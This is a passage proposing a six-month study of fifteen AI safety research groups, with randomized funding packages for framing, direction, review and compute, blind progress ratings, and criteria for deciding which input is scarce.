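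Alignment researchers will answer survey questions, though. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had data from about 125 of them. A more demanding study could probably recruit half as many if it paid them.

### A study of fifteen groups

One feasible version would follow 60 researchers for six months, 40 of them in ten empirical groups and 20 in five conceptual groups. The organisers could draw groups at random from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists organisations, their safety teams and research agendas. They would collect five kinds of data:

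- For one week each month, participants answer 25 random prompts about what they are doing and whether they are checking AI output. Conceptual researchers use one category for interleaved thinking, since the usual stages don't fit their work.
- Each group keeps a dated log of questions, experiments, proofs and results, and notes whether an item is waiting for a precise question, a senior decision, a reviewer or chips.
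- Participants estimate stage speedups for finished products, and some do a few tasks with AI randomly allowed or forbidden to calibrate the estimates.
- Group leaders report vacancies, how long they take to fill, and whether they turned applicants away for lack of money, headcount or supervision.
- Every two months, reviewers check a few packages of human and AI work in which the organisers have planted faults.

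If two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each monthly round estimates a 20% share of time to within about 5 percentage points for the empirical researchers and 7 for the conceptual ones. This would be precise enough to detect a large shift towards ideation but not a small one.

The organisers would also add inputs directly. After two months of ordinary records, each group would receive four $5,000 packages, one a month in random order. Three would each pay for about 33 hours of outside help at $150 an hour, one with framing, one with directing experiments and one with review. The fourth would buy about 230 agent-hours of computing power at the April project's price. The packages would cost $300,000 in total. If nobody suitable will help with framing for $150 an hour, that is some evidence that framing is scarce, and the organisers should record the price at which someone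 accepts.

A blind panel would rate each month's progress and review it again a year after the study began, because a better question may take months to show results. If monthly ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, a study of fifteen groups can detect a difference between two packages only if it is about 1.2 points or more. Among the five conceptual groups alone, the difference would have to be over 2 points, so their logs of what they were waiting for would be more useful than the ratings.

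| If the scarce input is said to be | These results would count against it |
|---|---|
| Conceptual framing | Work rarely waits for a precise question, and the framing package helps no more than the others. A measured framing speedup well above 2 before September 2027 would also count against Africa's forecast. |
| People who direct and judge | Senior decisions stay quick as experiments multiply, and blind raters score junior-led projects with the same tools as highly as senior-led ones. |
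| Review capacity | Reviewers catch faults in AI work as often and as quickly as in human work, and audits find no rise in defects. |
| Computing power | Groups leave chips idle, or extra chips bring more runs but no more answered questions. |

The organisers should set the thresholds, including what counts as "rarely", before they see any data. They should report results separately for groups that work on ready-made scores, because other people did much of their framing before the study began.
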